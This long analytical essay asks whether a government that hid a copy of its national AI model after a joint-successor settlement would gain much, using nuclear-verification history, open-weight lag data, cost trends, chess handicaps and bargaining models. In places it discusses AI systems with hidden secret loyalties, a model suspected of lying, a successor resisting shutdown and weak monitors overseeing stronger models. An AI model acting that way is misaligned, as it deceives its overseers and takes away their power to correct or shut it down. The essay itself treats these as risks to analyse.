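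Alex Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, questions whether a few bombs could coerce anyone. He argues that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities but bad at defeating armies, and that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the South gave up only when its armies were surrounded. Bollfrass adds that powers willing to disarm would already have accepted this and set up a way to answer any violation quickly with conventional forces.

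Some of the evidence in Schelling's own article supports this. He counts about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them. Britain's weapons did not stop Argentina from invading the Falklands, and America's did not win the war in Vietnam. But neither Britain nor the United States faced conquest in those wars, and Schelling was asking what a government would do if it were losing a major war. Bollfrass makes a good case that ten bombs would not let their owner rule the world, but he is less convincing on whether a government that stood to lose ten cities would send its army anyway.

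A government might also hide a bomb as insurance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces part of the resistance to disarmament to the fear that a rival will try to remove or control other countries' regimes, perhaps using new technology to win without all-out nuclear war. A government with that fear needs only to make an invader hesitate, not to conquer anyone. One or two bombs might be enough for that, which is a lower threshold than Schelling's scenarios require. However, a secret bomb can't deter anyone until its owner reveals it, which also reveals the violation.

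Schelling complained that hardly anyone in the revived abolition movement had asked whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer. He named the political scientist Charles Glaser as one of the few exceptions. In 1998 Glaser had called the case for nuclear disarmament flawed, and ten years later he returned to the subject in an essay on the instability of small numbers of weapons. The most substantial study on the other side was George Perkovich and James Acton's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), which drew 17 response papers from around the world. In one, Zia Mian wanted the debate to include nuclear secrecy and civil society's possible role in enforcing a ban. Both are important if whistle-blowers are the people most likely to expose a hidden bomb.

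### Eight kilograms of plutonium, one tonne of nerve agent

Inspectors need a threshold even when strategists can't agree on one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a "significant quantity", which Fetter gives as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly what a country would need for its first bomb, allowing for losses in processing. Experienced bomb-makers need less. Fetter assumes 4 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, so a former nuclear power could make two bombs from one significant quantity of plutonium.

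The agency also aims for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within three months for material in spent reactor fuel. It allows a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. These deadlines reflect how long a country would need to turn each material into a finished weapon component, which is the same reasoning as in Nitze's test.

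The quantities for chemical weapons are much larger and vary more. The Heritage Foundation had put the threshold at 500 tons for a war in Europe, while officials in the American debate over ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s cited about one tonne. The convention lets a member hold up to one tonne of the most tightly controlled agents for purposes such as research and protection. The two estimates probably differ mainly because the targets differ. Soldiers in a European war would have had masks and protective suits, and a general would have needed to contaminate a lot of ground, but a tonne of nerve agent could still kill a great many unprotected civilians.

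Protection could raise the threshold for nuclear weapons as well. Fetter suggests that if countries had extremely good defences against small nuclear attacks, a few hidden bombs might not be worth the risk of keeping. Reliable promises to punish a violator would have a similar effect. But a breakthrough in small-scale uranium enrichment would make cheating harder to detect. Fetter declines to say whether one illegal weapon or a hundred would be significant, because that depends on the state of the world when countries disarm.

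### What South Africa had to prove

South Africa built six nuclear bombs of the Hiroshima type in the 1980s and then gave them up, which no other country is known to have done. It began taking them apart in secret in July 1990 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty a year later as a country without nuclear weapons. President de Klerk revealed only in March 1993 that the bombs had existed. By then the government had destroyed documents as well as weapons, so inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened.

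The government gave the inspectors a history of the programme, a list of the people who had worked on it and access to any relevant site. The inspectors easily confirmed that six bombs' worth of enriched uranium was in storage. They found it much harder to establish that the enrichment plant at Valindaba had not made more, because the plant had produced considerably less than its design allowed. Officials said that accidents had shut the plant down and that it had also spent time making reactor fuel, but some outside observers were sceptical.

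The IAEA examined the plant's original handwritten operating records and judged them genuine. Its estimate of production from those records agreed with the government's declaration to within an acceptable margin of one significant quantity. By the agency's own measure, that is enough material for one bomb, so that much could still have been undeclared.

A second check went less well. All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant should come out in the product, the waste or the leftover depleted uranium (tails). At Valindaba, the estimates showed substantially more going in than coming out. Someone might have diverted material, but the operators had also kept poor records of the tails. About 370 tons of tails remained there in some 600 cylinders, and measuring them would have removed much of the doubt. The IAEA decided that the extra confidence was not worth the cost. It concluded that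 the amounts the plant could have produced were "consistent with the amounts declared", which is weaker than saying that South Africa had kept nothing.

Fetter thinks the inspectors' confidence was reasonable, partly because South Africa had little reason to cheat. It had no nuclear-armed enemy, and its government was more worried about who would control the bombs if the move to majority rule brought turmoil. Two rivals ending an arms race would have much stronger motives to hide something, and each would know this about the other.

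They would also have far more material to account for. South Africa had produced a few hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States has produced or acquired 111.4 tonnes of plutonium, and its records show 2.8 tonnes more than it can account for. Fetter sees no evidence that any of the 2.8 tonnes was lost or stolen, and attributes most of the gap to errors in measurement and record-keeping. But that much plutonium would be enough for 700 bombs at 4 kilograms each. A five per cent uncertainty about all the military material in the United States or Russia would be equivalent to about 5,000 bombs.

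Some American critics of arms control wanted the Soviet Union to prove that it had hidden nothing. SIPRI calls them the "metaphysical" school and treats the demand as impossible to meet. They liked to say that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden, which is true by definition. One senator objected to the phrase "adequately verifiable" by asking Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he had been adequately faithful to her, and Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative.

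Fetter similarly concludes that inspectors could not prove that Russia or China had kept no hidden bombs, so the United States would have to decide whether disarmament was worth the risk.

### How a hidden bomb ages

Fetter, like Nitze, expects hidden missiles that nobody can test to stop working after a while, which would help, but bombs last much longer. The main isotope in weapon-grade plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the amount will not noticeably shrink in a human lifetime. Other parts may need replacing every twenty or thirty years, depending on the design. A few trained people could check the weapons from time to time in an ordinary warehouse.

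The ingredient that runs out is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that some designs use to reach their full power, though a simple fission bomb doesn't need any. It has a half-life of about 12 years, so about 5.5 per cent disappears each year and only a quarter is left after 25 years. But Fetter estimates that just 50 grams would supply a dozen weapons, and replacing what decays would take less than 3 grams a year. A small secret accelerator could make this much, or the owner could wait until it needed the weapons and then take tritium from civilian stocks.

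Countries may still become more trusting over time, perhaps without good reason. Fetter says that ten years of inspections with no sign of cheating could greatly increase confidence in disarmament, even if the chance of finding a well-hidden stockpile barely rose.

### Better bombs and better models

A bomb hidden in 1990 would do as much damage to a city today as it would have done then, even if the other side had since invented better bombs. The other side could reduce the bomb's value by intercepting it or threatening to retaliate, but it wouldn't need better bombs to do either. In this sense the bomb's military value is absolute, since its effect depends on the weapon and the target. Some other things have relative value, which depends on how they compare with what the opponent has. An old chess program plays as well as it did when it was released, but it will lose nearly every game to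 a much stronger new one.

The literature on nuclear disarmament is not about AI, so applying this distinction to a hidden copy is an extrapolation. Much of a national model's value looks relative. Its advice on a military campaign or a negotiation is less useful if the opponent is getting better advice from the joint successor, and the software flaws it can find are no use if the successor has already found and fixed them. But some of its value may be closer to a bomb's. If the model can explain how to make a dangerous weapon, that explanation is still correct after a more capable model is built, though the offence-defence balance would affect how much harm the weapon could do. The copy could therefore lose most of its general usefulness but remain dangerous in a few respects.

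The number of hidden copies also matters less than the number of hidden warheads, because the owner of one file can run as many copies as it has chips for. An AI equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" would probably have to be an amount of compute. The reply that others would rearm also looks weaker for AI. Former nuclear powers might rebuild a bomb in weeks from material and factories they had kept, but a power that has complied with the AI settlement has no chips left to train a new model.

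On the other hand, the settlement leaves the powers with the joint successor, so they are far from disarmed. (If they had frozen AI development instead, Wiesner's reasoning suggests that secret work would be worth more.) The settlement is closer to another arrangement that Wiesner and Fetter both considered, in which countries disarm and an international force stays strong enough to deal with cheats. If the joint successor is able and willing to act against the cheater, the hidden copy is like ten warheads against 5,000. But if the successor can act only with the consent of both powers, the cheater can withhold its consent, and the wronged side may be little better off than a country with no weapons.

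## The case that a hidden copy soon stops mattering

If most of a national model's value is relative, a hidden copy should soon be worth little, because it starts out behind the joint successor and falls further behind every year. In its strongest form, this argument has four premises:

1. Most of the strategic value of an AI model comes from being ahead of the other side.
2. The hidden copy stays as it was, while the joint successor keeps improving.
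3. The joint successor controls nearly all the chips, chip factories and armed forces.
4. The joint successor can search for the copy and prepare against whatever the copy could do.

If all four premises are true, the owner has an outdated model, few machines to run it on, and an opponent that is ready for it. The premise about preparation is stronger than it may look, because a much more capable system can presumably do whatever the copy can do and so could work through the copy's options in advance.

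None of the work that supports these premises was written about this question. The nearest evidence on the value of being ahead is about companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the best downloadable models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best models anywhere by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to hold a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, and has to keep developing better models or compete on something else.

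*AI 2027* supports the premise about resources, because in its settlement a country that defects late has to fight most of its own infrastructure as well as its rival's. It also supports the premise about searching, but only by asserting it. The actual distribution of chips fits the premise about resources fairly well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A joint successor that received all the compute in both countries would have about four-fifths of the total. Reaching "nearly all" would require other countries to join the settlement or at least let inspectors watch their chips.

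### How fast models fall behind

The premise that the copy falls behind has by far the most evidence. The best stand-in for a hidden copy is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Once downloaded, the weights stay the same, as a hidden copy's would.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the number of days from the first date a publicly available closed model matched or beat an open-weight model's score on an index of progress to the date the open-weight model's weights became public. Most of the major releases he lists were two to six months behind at launch. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Its weights didn't change after that, so by 3 December, 29 days later,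 it was 93 days behind.

Other estimates vary with what they measure. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a wider gap for hacking ability alone, putting the leading open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, where the closed frontier was six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, which is presumably why trailing models look better on the public tests.

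These lags are all short because the trailing companies keep releasing new models. A hidden copy has no newer version to replace it. If it was level with the frontier when its owner hid it, it would be three years behind after three years. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lags are probably somewhat longer.

AI models can improve a great deal in a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 the best model AISI had tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. By December AISI had built a much harder range called Zero Energy,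 with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's result as 12 successes out of 12.

Suppose a power had hidden GPT-5.6 Sol, and the joint successor was as good as GPT-6 Astra. On this test, the hidden copy would be useless and the successor would never fail. But such a range has a single pass mark, so two models on either side of it look further apart than they are. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a broader set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard tasks, a little under half of GPT-6 Astra's 39%. Neither model solved any of the most difficult tasks.

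### The acceleration of 2026

The joint successor's rate of improvement determines how quickly the copy falls behind, and at OpenAI one measure of that rate has recently jumped. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. The measurement covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. If the model gives the piece that actually comes next a probability pᵢ, its average loss over N pieces is

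L = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ

and its perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among three equally likely options. Lower is better.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI had measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same text from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. By this measure, a model frozen after the change would fall as far behind in one year as an earlier one would have in seven.

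The faster rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that the most likely explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast fall is a one-off, and a copy hidden next year might become outdated more slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

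Two broader capability indexes show no break in trend where OpenAI's loss data do. In a research note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The evidence for an earlier acceleration is stronger. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of faster progress, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All these measures show the frontier advancing, so their differences do little to help the hidden copy.

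A better objection is that the copy's owner could keep improving it. After pretraining, developers improve a model with further training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight reasoning models whose pretraining was equally good, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that applied to a hidden copy, its owner could roughly halve the rate at which it falls behind.

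That is probably optimistic for a secret programme. Ivanov compared models from different dates, built by companies that publish methods and learn from each other, and says it is far from certain that the result applies to closed models. The owner would also need chips for the extra training and people who know the latest techniques. This would mean running a covert project rather than just a copy, and the gap would still keep growing.

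### What a gap on a test leaves out

A model that scores 10% lower on a benchmark doesn't give its owner 10% less power. One reason is that measures disagree about which models are far apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point about loss in general. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own loss curve in reply to Pachocki's.

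Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. A government that hid a copy of GPT-4 and tracked only loss would have thought for years that its copy was still competitive.

Capability scores are closer to what a government cares about, but the points on the scale have no fixed practical meaning. Epoch AI's four-month gap equals 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That comparison is useful to someone who has used both models, but it can't be converted into ships, money or lives. High scores don't guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a test in which its staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs. None of the models met the standard the staff would expect of an employee,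 including the two with the highest scores on the index.

A model's power also depends on how many copies its owner can run and what those copies can reach, so a benchmark would overstate the hidden copy's power. Epoch AI estimates that total AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips suit that work better. If total compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a hidden cluster of fixed size would have only about an eighteenth of its original share of the world's compute after three years, and its chips would be older and less suited to running agents.

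### What the same work would cost

Even on work that the copy can do just as well, the joint successor would do it more cheaply. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the successor's cost fell at that rate and the copy's never changed, work that cost $1,000 with either system on the day of the settlement would cost $77 with the successor after one year, about $6 after two, and 46 cents after three. By then the copy's owner would be paying about 2,200 times as much.

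This is only as reliable as the 13-fold figure, and estimates of the trend vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects several earlier ones. Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Erol and colleagues found falls of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test, MATH 500, and 3.23-fold on another, AIME 2024. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's data, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year.

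The copy's running cost could also fall. AI gets cheaper partly because new chips do more work per dollar and engineers find more efficient ways to run a given model. A hidden copy's owner could benefit from both if it could get the chips and follow the research, although the settlement might allow only chips that are designed not to run old models. But AI also gets cheaper because developers train small models that match older, larger ones, which an owner who only stores and runs a copy can't do. The table shows how much more the copy's owner would pay after three years if its own costs halve each year and if they don't.

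| Yearly fall in the successor's cost | Copy's cost never changes | Copy's cost halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold (AIME 2024) | 34 times as much | 4 times as much |
| 10-fold (Cottier and colleagues' low figure) | 1,000 times | 125 times |
| 13-fold (Epoch AI) | 2,200 times | 275 times |
| 24.5-fold (MATH 500) | 14,700 times | 1,840 times |

At Cottier and colleagues' high figure, the ratio would be a billion, which mainly shows that these trends shouldn't be extended very far. The calculation also assumes that progress continues at its present pace after the settlement. Some of the fall in prices comes from competition between companies, and a single system with no rivals might not improve as quickly. On the other hand, the example covers only work that the copy can do, and no amount of money would let it do work that only the joint successor can do.

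Cost matters most when there is a lot of work to do. A government can easily pay $1,000 for a task that costs its rival 46 cents, but it can't pay 2,200 times as much to run an economy, a research programme or the defence of every network in the country. The joint successor would also have the larger budget. With a thousand times the budget of the copy's owner, it would do about 2.2 million times as much work.

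A hidden copy also matters less over time because training a replacement takes less and less compute. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI concludes that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. It warns that these estimates rest on doubtful statistical assumptions and that some could be wrong by nearly a factor of ten. If the fall were tenfold a year, a government that had destroyed its model as agreed could train an equally good one three years later with a thousandth of the original compute, provided it had learned the new methods and found the chips. Hiding a copy would then have saved a cheating government rather little. The same trend would make the settlement harder to maintain, since it would have to stop people from training new models of that level as well as from keeping old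 ones.

### Chess engines with a handicap

Chess is one of the few fields in which people have measured what a weaker player needs in order to compete with a stronger one. Chess players use Elo ratings, which convert a rating gap into an expected score. If the weaker player is d points behind, its expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score 24%, and one rated 800 points below can expect 1%. A chess engine (a program that plays chess) can make up some of this gap by thinking longer. When an engine plays a copy of itself, doubling one side's time typically adds 100 points or more to that side's rating in very fast games and around 50 in slow ones. The table uses those two values to estimate how much extra time would cancel a given gap.

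| Rating gap | Weaker engine's expected score | Extra time needed at 100 points per doubling | Extra time needed at 50 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 400 | 9% | 16 times | 256 times |
| 800 | 1% | 256 times | 65,536 times |

The time a weaker engine needs to match a stronger one grows exponentially with the gap between them, and the true figures for large gaps are probably higher, since each doubling of time adds less strength than the one before. So a weaker engine can catch up with a slightly better one by running for longer, but soon runs out of time against a much better one. The owner of a hidden copy would be at a time disadvantage, because the joint successor has far more compute and uses it more efficiently.

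Chess programs show how far better software can compensate for slower hardware. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second. It won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, and its results corresponded to a rating of about 2,900, higher than Kasparov's had ever been. Ten games against weaker opponents are thin evidence for an exact rating, but twelve years of better programming had roughly made up for a ten-thousandfold disadvantage in speed. At Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year, AI costs would fall ten-thousandfold in about three and a half years.

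The other way to handicap a chess engine is to take away some of its pieces. In 2007 the engine Rybka started every game of a match against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest a pawn down and still won 5½–2½. A knight is worth about three pawns, and in 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when Komodo started each game without one. With equal pieces, Smerdon would have been lucky to get a draw. More recently, programmers have trained engines to play with a piece missing, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. The handicap that a strong player can overcome has therefore been growing.

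Smerdon's result shows that a large enough head start in resources can overcome a large advantage in skill. If a hidden copy came with half a country's army and data centres, it might be dangerous for a long time. But under the settlement those resources belong to the joint successor, so the hidden copy would have fewer resources as well as less skill.

### Contests the owner can avoid

Chess is a favorable example for the argument because both players want the same thing, both can see the whole board, and neither can decline to play. Much of the rivalry between states is similar. In trade negotiations, weapons research, intelligence analysis and long conventional wars, both sides are trying to do the same kind of thing, and the one that does it better usually wins. The four premises make a strong case that a hidden copy would lose symmetrical contests like these, and that its chances would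 get worse every year. They don't show that it would lose every contest, because its owner has some choice about which ones to enter.

The joint successor works for both powers, so it already gives the cheater better advice, research and software than the hidden copy could. The copy is therefore useless for everyday work from the first day. A government would use it for tasks that the joint successor would refuse or report to the other side. The alternatives for those tasks are human staff or whatever ordinary software the settlement allows. The size of the joint successor's lead doesn't change how the copy compares with those alternatives, though it does affect whether the government's plan succeeds.

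The evidence from companies is also a poor guide to what would happen under the settlement. An old model loses its market value largely because competitors soon offer something as good, and before long people can run an equivalent on a home computer. If the settlement worked, this would stop, because the national models would be gone and inspectors would be watching the chips. The hidden copy might then be the only powerful AI controlled by a single government. Even as it fell behind the joint successor, it would still be better than anything else its owner could use in secret.

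Some tasks also have a standard that doesn't rise as frontier models improve. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's quickest success on Zero Energy cost an estimated $50 in compute, although no security team was watching the network and a setup error had given the model a head start. If a hidden copy could do a job like that, the job would still cost about $50 three years later, and the owner wouldn't care that the joint successor could do it for two cents. Success would depend on whether anyone had fixed the network. Defenders are often slow to do so, as Lee (2026) demonstrated in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* by showing that an open-weight model could take advantage of security fixes that had not yet reached users. Comparing the models' abilities can't answer questions about the offence-defence balance, such as whether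 a much stronger defender would close these gaps in time and whether an attacker needs only one of them.

A cheater who accepts this argument and expects the copy to be nearly useless in three years has a reason to use it in the first year, when the joint successor's lead is smallest and the successor has had the least time to search and prepare. The gradual handover in *AI 2027* makes this worse in one respect, because the cheater still controls a large part of its own infrastructure for much of that period. The copy could therefore be most dangerous during the transfer, before the argument's premise about resources becomes true.

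## The case that a hidden copy keeps its value

A hidden copy could stay valuable even if it falls behind as fast as the figures suggest. Its owner might use it to develop a rival to the joint successor, or to cause a kind of harm that requires only a fixed level of ability, which an old model would keep. Both possibilities depend on technical questions about compute and defences. A government could also have reasons for keeping a copy that don't depend on those questions, including one that would appeal to a government with no plans to attack anybody.

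### Insurance

A power that joins the settlement gives up its own AI and relies on a system with no track record. The joint successor might break down, the powers might have to shut it down, or one of them might discover that the system had favoured the other. In any of these cases, a power that had kept a working model would recover first.

The worry about favouritism has some basis. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that developers could give an AI system a hard-to-detect secret loyalty, so that it pretends to serve the law while working for someone else. The paper is about coups, but a joint successor could have the same defect.

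The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states fight mainly because they hide information about their strength or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Delaney applies this argument to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* and thinks that both problems, especially the lack of trust, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to superintelligence. Distrust would remain after the settlement ended the race, since neither power can be sure how a far stronger system will treat it in ten years.

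In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, saved older models help a company investigate and replace Agent-4, which it suspects of lying. Researchers take frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The versions can't coordinate a story, and their contradictions help persuade the company to shut Agent-4 down. The company then restarts Agent-3 and other older models to carry on the work. The replacement, Safer-1, uses pretraining from the even older Agent-2. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but people can follow its reasoning.

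The successor's lead hardly affects the copy's value as insurance, because the owner would need the copy only once the successor was gone, when the rival would have no model at all. As both economies come to depend on the successor, losing it would do more damage, so even a badly outdated replacement might become more valuable. But the old chips that can run the copy will wear out, and better training methods could let the rival replace its lost model sooner. I guess these effects roughly cancel, so the insurance value stays level or grows a little.

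However, a hidden copy protects against less than it seems to. It is poor protection against flaws that it shares with the successor. Consensus-1 is dangerous in *AI 2027* because two untrustworthy AIs designed it, and a government that had kept a copy of one of them would still have an untrustworthy AI. It might be better to save an older, weaker model. A copy also helps little if the successor goes wrong but keeps running. In the story's darker ending, the company relies mostly on Agent-2 to monitor Agent-5, but Agent-2 is far too weak to do so effectively.

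A power that keeps its nuclear weapons already has some protection against conquest. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that even AI with human-level ability in every area is unlikely to make a disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable. Nobody could test such an attack realistically, and the defender could use decoys or keep its systems off networks. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional forces could not safely invade. If the settlement lets states keep their nuclear weapons, a hidden model adds little protection against conquest, though it would still help if the settlement broke down.

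### A backup that both powers guard

If insurance were the only motive, the powers could provide it openly. The simplest method is to save dated versions of the joint successor, as companies do with other software, and go back to the last good one when an update fails. This wouldn't help with a flaw that was there from the start. To insure against that, the powers could seal encrypted copies of both national models, along with enough old chips to run them, in a site that both powers guard.

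| What goes wrong | With a secret copy | With a jointly guarded backup |
|---|---|---|
| An update damages the successor | The owner recovers first | Engineers restore an earlier version of the successor |
| The powers agree to shut the successor down | The owner recovers first, but may reveal that it cheated | Both restart their old models together |
| The successor favours one power | The other power can use its copy, if it kept one | The favoured power can refuse to open the site |
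| The successor resists being shut down | The owner has an outmatched ally | Both have outmatched allies, if they can reach them |

For ordinary failures, the open backup is better insurance because engineers can test it every year without fear of discovery, and it can include far more hardware than anyone could hide. The secret copy's one advantage is that its owner recovers before its rival. A government that only wants insurance has no reason to mind if its rival recovers on the same day, so a government that does mind wants a lead.

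A simple inequality describes the choice. Let p be the chance that a government will need its copy, G what it would gain by having one, q the chance of discovery and L the loss from discovery. Keeping a secret copy pays if

p·G > q·L

At a failure risk of 2% a year, p is about 18% over ten years, which is high enough to tempt a cautious government. A shared backup doesn't change p, but it reduces G to whatever a private copy adds beyond the shared one. It probably also raises L, because a government that gets caught can no longer say it was only being careful.

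This arrangement is weakest in the third row of the table. If both powers have to turn a key, the one that the successor favours will refuse. Cryptography offers a partial solution, which is to split a key into pieces so that any large enough group of holders can rebuild it. For example, each power could hold two of five pieces and a neutral country the fifth, with any three enough to rebuild the key. Neither power could open the backup alone, but a wronged power could do it by convincing the neutral country. Alternatively, the two powers could agree to what is in effect a withdrawal clause, under which either may open the site on its own, on condition that this releases both models at once.

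Neither version helps if the successor controls the armed forces and seizes the site first. A secret copy is safer in that case, because the successor doesn't know where it is. So a government could still have an honest reason to hide a copy if it fears that the successor, the guards and the neutral country might all fail it together. That fear isn't absurd, but no inspection could remove it, and a government planning an attack could just as easily claim to have it.

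Governments might also hesitate to hand over a model full of military secrets. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that monitoring AI would require intrusive access to states' military and economic secrets, because its civilian and military uses are so entangled. Encryption addresses much of this concern, since the guards need to know only that the file is there and that nobody has opened it. They would still have to trust that it contained a working model, though either power could test its own file before it was sealed.

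An open backup gives thieves a known target and gives each power a fallback if it wants to leave the settlement. I still expect it to remove most of the good-faith reasons for keeping a secret copy.

### Bargaining with a strength nobody can see

A hidden copy might also get its owner a better deal. The discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem* (2017), the source of the four-step merger, also considered how AIs could bargain over hidden advantages. The optimist in that discussion accepted that a merged AI would have to favour whichever side could do more damage. If one side had a button that could destroy half of what the other valued, the merged AI would give the button owner's goals more weight, which means a larger share, s, in the merger formula.

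But the other side has to believe the button is real. Suppose A demands a larger share because it would win a war. B asks for proof, and A replies that proving it would give away its advantage. The optimist proposed that they agree on a way to check the claim, and that B commit beforehand to give A more if the check succeeds. B could do this by building its own successor AI while A watches, so that A can see the promise is built in.

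Other participants objected to this. Telling B that a secret advantage exists gives B a reason to look for it. The advantage might also be a way of breaking commitments. To prove that its promise was real, B might have to share its source code and give up its own secrets. One commenter concluded that the sides would need a neutral arbiter in control of all the relevant resources, so they would have to create a merged AI before they could start bargaining over the merger.

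DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, have a formal model of a very similar problem. Country 1 offers Country 2 a share of some territory worth 1 in total, and they go to war if Country 2 refuses. Country 2 wins with probability p_S if its army is strong and p_W if it is weak, and the war costs the two countries c₁ and c₂. Country 1 can't tell which army it faces. It makes a low offer, which only a weak country would accept, if it thinks the probability of a strong army is below

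(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂)

For example, if p_S is 0.6, p_W is 0.3 and each side's cost is 0.1, the threshold is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If Country 1 thinks there is only a 40% chance that Country 2's army is strong, it offers 0.2. A strong Country 2 expects 0.5 from fighting, so it fights.

A strong Country 2 doesn't let inspectors in because, in the model, anyone who inspects its army also learns the location of a weak point. Country 1 would then raise its offer to 0.5, which is no more than Country 2 expects from war, and attack the weak point as well. Country 2 can solve this by revealing everything only if Country 1 has already committed to give it 0.6 and leave the weak point alone. Country 1 then keeps 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would expect from a war.

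A hidden copy fits the model rather well, with the copy as the secret strength and its location as the weak point. But the solution requires commitments that the other side can verify and information that nobody can fake, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems can't meet these requirements. Unlike an army, a file can also be duplicated, so an owner who surrenders one copy for a larger share can keep another and demand another increase next year. The other side would expect this and might refuse to offer a larger share at all.

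After the settlement, an owner who reveals a copy also admits to having hidden it. The owner has trouble proving that the copy exists unless it uses the copy for something the successor would refuse to do, because a clever answer could have come from the successor.

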